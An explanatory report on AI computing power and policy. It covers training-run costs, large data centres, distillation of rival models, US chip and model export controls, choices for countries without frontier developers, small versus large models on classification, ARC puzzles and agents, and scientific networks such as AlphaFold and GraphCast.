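Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The largest training run on public record is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 24 times as much as GPT-4. It also estimates that the run used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 processor time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These figures are quite uncertain because they depend on vague public statements by xAI. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

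The processors in a large training run constantly exchange results, so companies concentrate them in huge sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It could draw 1,246 megawatts and had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one model, in about a week it could supply the processor time needed to train Grok 4. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

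Researchers estimate these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and the estimates can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated earlier that November, put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts and ranked it behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The cost of entry is clearer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3–5 billion.

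The final training run is also only a small part of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, less than 10% of it on final runs. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, failed ideas and unreleased models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs.

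A follower should be able to skip many experiments because the leader has already shown what works, and so spend a larger share of its spending on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share is high only because of one video model, and drops to about 12% without it. The evidence that followers save money by skipping experiments is therefore weak.

### Reaching it later

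Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. Woodward and Rogoyski use a common estimate, that the requirement halves every eight months, which makes each operation worth almost 3 times as much each year. Another estimate is about 6 times a year, and a third, based on recent models, is between 16 and 60. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run as good as Grok 4's $490 million one would cost:

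| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $163 million | $54 million |
| 6 times | $82 million | $14 million |
| 16 times | $31 million | $1.9 million |
| 60 times | $8 million | $140,000 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The lowest is based on how well language models predict text, so it reflects improvements in pre-training but misses most of what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add later. The middle estimate is based on scores on many tests, so it also reflects gains from those later stages.

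The highest estimates come from taking a score that a leading model has reached and finding the later model that matched it with the least compute. Many of these later models were trained on the outputs of larger ones, and their totals leave out the compute used to train the larger models. Some developers also tune their models to the tests. Nobody knows whether a rate measured over a year or two, mostly on fairly small models, would hold for a model as large as Grok 4.

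The high figures may be right about what a follower must spend, since a follower can also learn from larger models, but they are a poor guide to how fast the whole field is improving. Even for a follower, matching Grok 4 for $140,000 after two years would be very surprising, so a 3- to 6-fold improvement per year is a safer assumption for planning.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a cheap follower. The company reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers the final run, from pre-training to fine-tuning. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the processors. The company later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, its reasoning model, but that covers only the extra training that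 turned V3 into R1.

If final training runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as Denain and Wu found at the other three companies, all of that computing cost roughly $25–58 million. This is several times the famous figure, but about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research computing that year.

### Copying a model by distillation

A developer who wants to distil a rival's model, the "teacher", first writes or collects many questions on the skills it wants, such as programming or using tools. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It discards answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pre-training. Usually it goes on to reinforcement learning, which then starts from a model that already solves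 many of the problems.

The calculation is small. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Denain and Wu report. Suppose that each answer was 2,000 tokens long, which makes 26 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training a student with 50 billion active parameters on them takes

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (26 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

A hundred processors, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could train the student on the answers in a little over two days. Pre-training the same student on 15 trillion tokens would take almost 600 times as much computing. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $390,000, far more than the computing needed to train on them.

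Distillation weakens controls on chips because the teacher's developer uses a great deal of hardware to find out how to produce good answers, but a copier abroad can then collect those answers over the internet. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that even the strictest controls on hardware can't stop this, because a copier needs only a subscription. He writes that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that a White House memo called the interfaces an "unprotected pipeline". Anthropic is a competitor, but it can see its own logs, so its accusations are good evidence that someone collected the answers, though weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

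Elbaum thinks distillation very likely explains a significant part of China's progress. He reasons that the United States has about three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 15%, so Chinese companies don't have enough to discover everything themselves. But they could also have learned from published research or found more efficient methods of their own. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but they give this little weight because text written by Claude is common on the web.

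He is concerned about the American military, which builds many of its systems on commercial models. If a rival can distil a new model before the Pentagon has integrated it into its systems, the military loses the advantage before it can use it. He wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies to learn of new abilities early, and to negotiate a period of exclusive use before public release. A recent executive order already created a framework for federal access up to 30 days before release.

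A month would help only if the Pentagon could put a new model to use very quickly. The best open models are already about six months behind, so a month adds perhaps a sixth to the time available. A much longer period would cost the companies a lot of revenue, in a market where the best model changes every few weeks.

A copier also needs a base model to train. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable assistant for $600, while training Meta's Llama cost $82,000. The comparison is misleading because the Stanford team started from Llama's published weights. Its $600 paid for answers from an OpenAI model and a little fine-tuning, on top of the $82,000 Meta had already spent.

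Distilling a model requires access to it, which a company can limit by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or withholding its best model. To surpass its teacher, the student also needs reinforcement learning, in which it makes a huge number of attempts at hard problems. Those attempts require many processors, so a country short of chips can get close to the leader through distillation but will struggle to overtake it.

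### Running a million copies

Suppose two countries both have the weights of Mistral Large 4, which needs about 98 billion operations per token. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second, but it uses only a small part of this capacity when a model is writing. If it uses 10%, it produces about 1,000 tokens per second, enough for 20 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. By this rough estimate, Colossus 2 could run 30 million agents at once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's, enough for about 2 million agents.

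These agents don't have to be in the same place, unlike the processors in a training run, so national totals matter more than the largest site. By Elbaum's figures, the American advantage in those totals is about five to one, and it would remain even if every model were free to download.

How much five times as many agents achieve depends on the work. If a task can be attempted repeatedly and a program can recognise success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

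1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for a single attempt. When p is 5%, ten attempts succeed 40% of the time and fifty succeed 92% of the time. When p is 50%, ten attempts already succeed 99.9% of the time, and the other forty are wasted. Extra chips therefore help most with problems that the model can barely solve, provided that someone can check the answers cheaply. They help much less when the agents must wait for a factory to build something or for a laboratory to test it.

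An organization can also have a large stock of chips without leading in models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Cloud companies, other businesses and governments used the rest. Many of them could run an open-weight model on a very large scale without having trained a model themselves.

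### Chip controls and withheld models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the outgoing Biden administration limited how much computing power most countries could import, exempted eighteen close allies, and for the first time put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew these rules in May 2025, before the main obligations took effect. That December the president said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

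American policy has thus loosened at some times and tightened at others. Elbaum reported that Congress was advancing a bill in June 2026 to restrict rivals' ability to make their own chips. The controls on China were still in force in October 2026. The difference between Colossus 2 and Horinger suggests that they matter, though American companies' higher spending also explains part of it. A developer can work around a partial restriction, as DeepSeek did with V3. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The mathematical models suggest that the controls only delay a rival, but a delay can still be worth having if it comes at the right time.

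In 2026 the American government began to control access to finished models too. In early June, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use Mythos or Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and foreign users got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

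According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a June executive order set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

Withholding a model excludes others more completely than withholding chips, because it takes effect within days and prevents distillation as well as use. It is also expensive, because the companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and customers who have lost a service once will look for a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still have denied the service in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They also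 recall that American controls on encryption in the 1990s failed because the knowledge spread in academic papers and free software, which is also how open-weight models spread.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so other countries have to decide how much to depend on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on two unknowns: how fast frontier models improve, and how large the "frontier premium" is, their term for the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

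| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the scenario closest to a decisive advantage. One company or a small group learns to prevent distillation and keep its methods secret, more computing power brings dramatic gains, and American controls keep China short of chips. The gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly, and the United States restricts the best ones to its own agencies and a few allies. In that world, a smaller country's best protection may be to supply something the leader can't do without, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

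Progress in 2026 has been fast, and the premium, measured in months, has been fairly small. This puts the world nearer to Transform or Die, where almost any country can get strong models and the main danger is being slow to use them. But the government's actions in June fit Chokepoint World better. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more aggressive restrictions if models acquire military abilities well beyond those of Mythos. A country could therefore lose some of its access even if the technical gap hasn't grown.

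Almost none of these countries can build a frontier model at home. The European Union plans four or five centres of about 100,000 processors each, while Woodward and Rogoyski note that Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others share the cost of developing models. The club would still have to buy most of its processors from American companies.

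Running someone else's model costs far less. Woodward and Rogoyski think a government could set up its own computers to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an open model for a national language would cost a few million more. They think this would be enough for sorting through logs or reviewing code, but doubt it would be enough for cyber defence, because attackers may have better models.

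Open-weight models are also less reliable as insurance than they look, because China could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the hardware to run them. Nobody can withdraw copies already on a country's own computers, although they will fall behind without updates.

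The Austrian institute oiip is more optimistic. It accepts that the United States and China are in a race that only one can win, but thinks other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model. This seems right for office work and much of public administration, but is less convincing when an opponent with a frontier model is trying to break into a country's computers.

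### Networks that chip controls don't reach

Chip controls are aimed at data centres, which most task-specific networks don't need. Epoch AI surveyed publicly disclosed models up to about mid-2025 and found none in biology or game playing that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Consider a small vehicle detector that performs 9 billion operations on each image. Training takes about three times as many, as it does for a language model. If the developer has 100,000 labelled images and shows each one to the network 300 times, the total is

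3 × (9 × 10^9) × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 8 × 10^17 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 600 million times as much computation as training the detector. A single gaming card sustaining 2 × 10^13 operations per second could train the detector in about 11 hours. Running it on 30 images a second takes less than 3 × 10^11 operations per second, which a computer small enough for a drone can handle.

Some specialised networks need more. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own processors. That is about 21,500 processor-hours, which a university could afford, compared with 246 million for Grok 4. A few narrow systems need as much computing power as large language models. Epoch AI suspects that the video generators Sora and Veo 2 each took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

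To stop a rival from training vehicle detectors, a government would have to block the rival's imports of ordinary gaming graphics cards and remove the ones already in people's homes. Data is usually harder for the rival to get than hardware. The rival needs thousands of labelled pictures of the right vehicles, taken from the right height and in all kinds of weather. An army that already flies drones over a battlefield collects such pictures every day.

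## Small and large models compared on the same tasks

Cheap hardware helps only if a model small enough to run on it can do the job. To suffice, a model must meet a given performance threshold on a given task at an acceptable cost, and changing any of these can change whether it suffices. A network that classifies 95% of film reviews correctly suffices for a studio that wants a rough average, but not for one that needs 96%. Its score on reviews also doesn't measure how well it would sort legal complaints. In a war or a cyberattack, the threshold rises over time because opponents improve.

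A fair comparison gives both models the same data, tunes them with equal effort, counts all the costs, and includes test inputs unlike those in training. Few published comparisons do all of this. Most compare a small model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples with a large one given only written instructions and perhaps a few examples. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) acknowledges that large models may not perform their best with instructions alone. Cost figures often exclude paying people to label the examples, which also favours the small model. The large model may benefit instead when the test is old and public, because the test and its answers may have been in its training text.

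Researchers also lack an agreed measure of efficiency. Dwyer (2026) found in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* that some studies report accuracy and others report speed, memory or training time, and that there is no standard way to combine quality with model size and computing power.

### Sorting text into categories

A lot of office work is sorting texts into categories, for example complaints by department or news by topic. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three small models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets. The small models were BERT, a 2018 model whose usual version has about 110 million parameters, and its descendants RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These models give a probability for each category, whereas a large language model has to write out its answer.

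He scored the models by F1, averaged over the categories. For each category, precision (P) is the share of texts the model put there that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of texts belonging there that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Best small model | Best large model | Small model, cost per million texts | Large model, cost per million texts |
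|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $33 | $2,120 |
| Short review extracts (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $8 | $600 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $10 | $441 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7 | $753 |

Claude was the best large model each time. Its costs in the last two rows are calculated from token counts and prices. The small models ran on two ordinary processor cores with 2 GB of memory.

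The small models clearly lost only on the long film reviews. Claude, given instructions alone, scored 96.45 on these at $1,175 per million reviews. That is $1,142 more than the best small model would cost, for about 16,000 fewer mistakes, or roughly 7 cents per mistake avoided. A company that loses a dollar on every misread review should pay that, but a studio that only wants an average wouldn't.

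Labelling also adds to the cost of the small model. At an assumed 5 cents per label, the training labels for the film reviews would cost $1,250, and the small model would have to process about 1.1 million reviews before its lower running cost made up for this. For AG News, the labels would cost $6,000 and the break-even point would be about 14 million articles, though a smaller training set might be enough. Nobody fine-tuned the large models in this experiment, so it can't show how they would score with the same training data.

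Fine-tuning seems to matter most when the categories depend on the annotators' conventions. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that large models given only instructions matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at judging sentiment. Most of them did worse than the fine-tuned model at identifying a text's genre or topic, where the right answer depends on the annotators' guidelines. A model can recognize an angry review without knowing those guidelines, but it has to learn where a particular project draws the line between news and opinion. But some large models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones on every task.

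*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) makes a stronger claim for small models. On a political science task, fine-tuned models beat language models 100 to 6,000 times their size, and larger models tended to do worse overall. But the fine-tuned models were also the small ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from size and how much from tuning. The commercial models included Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, which are among their makers' cheaper models. The result is good evidence that buying access to a large model is no substitute for fine-tuning on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that a large model would lose after the same fine-tuning. Bucher and Martini found a similar advantage for small fine-tuned models in 2024, on news, tweets and speeches.

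The evidence on clinical language is older and less clear. In 2023, Lehman and colleagues tested twelve models with between 220 million and 175 billion parameters on health records, and small models specialised in clinical text beat much larger ones that were only prompted. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that a review of healthcare text classification by Sakai and Lam made no general recommendation, and suggests that some winners may just have been lucky in the sample of test texts. Such luck is a serious problem in small tests. With 400 texts and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between the models on AG News.

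### A specialist that general models overtook

A specialised model can be large and still do worse than a general one. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text. Later that year Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4, which had no special financial training, beat BloombergGPT on several financial tests.

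BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters and was trained on about 570 billion tokens, so by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) its training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is more than a hundred times as much. The financial text may well have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to make up for that difference. A company with valuable data of its own would now probably fine-tune an existing model, or let one search the data, instead of training a new model from scratch.

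### Tiny networks and visual puzzles

BERT and BloombergGPT both learned from a broad range of text before being used for particular tasks. A few far smaller networks, trained only on puzzles, have scored surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a test François Chollet introduced in 2019. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles.

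In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) solved many of them with the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters. The network keeps the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then revises the answer once. Three cycles make a round, and the network runs up to 16 rounds.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
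|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training the tiny network took about three days on four H100 processors, or fewer than 300 processor-hours. Grok 4 scored better, but its training took more than 800,000 times as many processor-hours. Adding layers to the tiny network made it perform worse, probably because the bigger network memorised the few training puzzles instead of learning from them.

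The gap was wider on very hard Sudokus. After training on 1,000 puzzles, one version of the tiny network solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones, while DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none. But that version solved no mazes, and the version that solved 85.3% of the mazes solved only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Each task needed its own training and, for the best results, its own design. A fair comparison should also include ordinary software, since a large language model can write a short conventional program that solves any Sudoku.

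The figure of 7 million parameters is misleading for ARC because it leaves out a large table of learned numbers. When the network answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an ID for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It uses the ID to look up 512 numbers that it learned during training. Every variant of a puzzle, made by rotating the grids or swapping colours, has its own entry in the table. With up to 1,000 variants of each of 960 puzzles, the table could hold as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself.

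*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's score fell from 40% to zero when the identification numbers were replaced with blank or random ones. This is expected, since the network has no information about the rule without the right number. The network must therefore train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle, whereas a large language model can read them in its prompt. The 40% score depends on a vote among answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle. With a single attempt, the network scored 29.25%.

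The foundation that runs the contest had already examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on which the tiny network builds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41% the model's developers claimed on public ones. An ordinary network of the same size came within about 5 points of the model, whose developers had credited its brain-inspired design. Revising the answer repeatedly mattered much more than that design, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. When the foundation trained the model only on the examples from the 400 puzzles it had to solve, leaving out 560 others, the score fell only to 31%. So the model had mostly learned the rules of those particular puzzles, and little that carried over to others.

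NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with a different kind of small model, a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. It solved 24% of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per attempt. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 per attempt. Each solved puzzle therefore cost $0.83 with NVIDIA's model and $5.85 with Claude, although the two faced different sets of hidden puzzles. On these figures, the small model is better value if solving about a quarter of the puzzles is enough. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that the tiny network reached only 6.67% under the contest's limits on computing.

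Frontier models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the tiny network's advantage over leading language models lasted only months. A buyer who needs most of the puzzles solved now has to use a large model. But the large models may also have become partly specialised. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. Scaffolds also helped. Chollet and colleagues verified one, from the company Poetiq, that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

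Small models still win prizes in contests that limit computing power. ARC Prize reported that in June 2026 a small open-source language model that writes and runs its own Python code won the first round of the contest for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games.

### NVIDIA's case for small models in agents

Most paid work is very different from solving puzzles. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools through a scaffold, may call its model many times to finish one job, and most of the calls are routine. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small language models should handle most of these calls because they are already capable enough, suit agents better, and cost less. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device.

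Some small models have matched larger ones on particular tests. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models with 30 billion at common-sense reasoning and writing code. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Agents also don't need everything a general model can do. If a program expects data in one exact format, a model's ability to produce five others doesn't help, and the model might occasionally use the wrong one.

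Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. The saving is smaller compared with a mixture-of-experts model. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be only seven times cheaper if cost depended only on the amount of computation.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of model calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs through the screen. These estimates are judgements based on what each agent uses its model for. The paper doesn't test the agents with small models in place, so the figures don't measure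 how often the agents would still finish their jobs.

They also describe how to move an agent's work from a large model to small ones. A company first records the agent's calls to the large model, except its conversations with users, along with the answers and any tool use. It then removes personal and confidential details. Once the company has about 10,000 to 100,000 examples, a program groups similar calls into tasks, such as extracting data or summarising one type of document. Engineers choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the recorded examples. They may also distil it from the large model. The small model then takes over those calls, and the company repeats the process as the work changes.

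The most common objection that Belcak and colleagues answer is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that such comparisons usually leave out fine-tuning, that a small model can use more computation on each answer, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. The last reply is the least convincing because it depends on breaking up the problem correctly, and they themselves expect large models to remain better at planning and handling unexpected errors.

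Another objection is that a large model shared by thousands of customers keeps its processors busy, while a specialized small model may sit idle. Suppose a small model is 20 times cheaper at full load. If its processors work 10% of the time and the large model's work 70%, its cost advantage shrinks to about threefold. Belcak and colleagues accept that this question is open, and that large models may stay dominant simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

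NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells processors for data centres and graphics cards for home computers, and the paper cites NVIDIA's own small models and software as evidence. Cheaper agents could reduce demand for its most expensive chips, or increase it if people used agents much more. NVIDIA states that the views in the paper are the researchers' own.

### What mixing models saves

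If a small model handles a share s of equal-sized calls, and each costs a fraction r of what the large model would charge, the total cost compared with using only the large model is

1 − s(1 − r)

With r at 1/20, the estimates for the three agents give:

| Agent | Share of calls to the small model | Cost compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open Operator | 40% | 62% |
| MetaGPT | 60% | 43% |
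| Cradle | 70% | 34% |

Making the small model even cheaper would hardly help. Even if it were free, Cradle would cost 30% as much as before, because the large model would still handle the other 30% of calls. Those calls are probably longer, and if each used five times as many tokens as a routine call, the saving would drop from about two thirds to 30%.

A small model's extra mistakes add up over a long job. In a hypothetical job of 20 calls that must all succeed, a large model that gets each call right 99.5% of the time finishes 90% of jobs. If a small model that is right 98% of the time takes over 14 of the calls, the agent finishes only 73% of jobs, though each finished job costs less than half as much. The saving is worthwhile if a program can spot the failures and run those jobs again, but not if a failure means paying the wrong supplier.

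A system that combines a small and a large model works best when the small model's confidence scores identify the cases that are too hard for it. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model sorted survey answers by topic and passed an answer to GPT-3.5 only when its confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 is old, but the method would work with a newer model. The method is harder to apply to an agent's open-ended calls, because a model that writes text doesn't automatically give a reliable probability that the text is right.

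### Small models made with large ones

In NVIDIA's procedure, a company pays for a large model until it has collected enough answers to train a smaller replacement. The replacement may be good enough in use, but the company couldn't have made it this way without the large model. Some of the small models that Belcak and colleagues cite also depended on a large one. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models on the outputs of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. If small models get their abilities from large ones, their success is partly due to large models, and whoever has the best large model can also make the best specialists first.

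Not every small model depends on a large one. BERT is older than today's large language models, and people can label its training examples. The Tiny Recursive Model started from random weights and learned from public puzzles. A vehicle detector learns from labelled photographs, although a large model might now do some of the labelling. Small models depend most on large ones where a task needs reasoning or general knowledge and human-made examples are scarce or expensive.

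Even then, a large model's advantage may not last long, because a company can use its answers to train a small model. Suppose the company needs 50,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, they cost $750. After training, the small model works without the large one, so the large model's supplier can't switch it off. The company will need the large model again when the task changes, and a small model trained only on the large model's answers will also learn its mistakes, unless people or programs check the answers.

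The large model that teaches a small one only has to be good at the task in question, and for routine work an open-weight model six months behind the leaders will often do. A country that relies on small specialist models therefore still needs access to a large model, but it doesn't need to lead in developing one. To stop it from making more specialist models, a rival would have to cut off every model good enough to teach the task, including the open-weight ones already on the country's own computers.

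## Scientific research: specialised networks and general models

Two major successes of neural networks in science did not need a large language model. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Weather-forecasting networks now run daily alongside the physics-based models that forecasters have used for decades. General models reached the research frontier later. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their general models had made discoveries in mathematics and biology. Anthropic also uses Claude to help build its next models, which matters more than these discoveries for whether a lead can last.

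### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures, and many of those entries covered only part of the protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

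Calculating a protein's shape from physics alone proved too hard. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to evolutionary evidence instead. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other. Comparing versions of the protein from many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain lie close together.

AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's amino acid sequence, a set of related sequences and, where available, the structures of a few similar proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network represents the relationship between every pair of amino acids, places each amino acid in space, and then feeds its answer back in to refine it. It predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens and estimates how reliable each part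 of the prediction is. It has roughly 90 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a small language model.

The team trained it on structures released up to April 2018. They then had a first version predict the structures of about 356,000 more proteins. Training a new network from scratch on a mixture of real and predicted structures improved accuracy considerably.

AlphaFold competed in CASP, a contest held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't made public. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, competitors usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

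Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at that pace, the old methods would have reached AlphaFold's level in the 2070s. A straight line is a crude forecast, but the record up to 2016 gave little reason to expect AlphaFold's result in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It is also less accurate for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another, DNA and drug molecules. The company did not release the code at first, but other groups published similar models within about six months.

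### Tomorrow's weather

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and solve the equations of physics for each one on a supercomputer. GraphCast, an influential early alternative from Google DeepMind, learned from past weather instead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The network has 36.7 million parameters. It receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at about a million points around the globe. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next.

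GraphCast had smaller errors than the best single forecast from the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training. The comparison left out rain because the training data on rain were unreliable.

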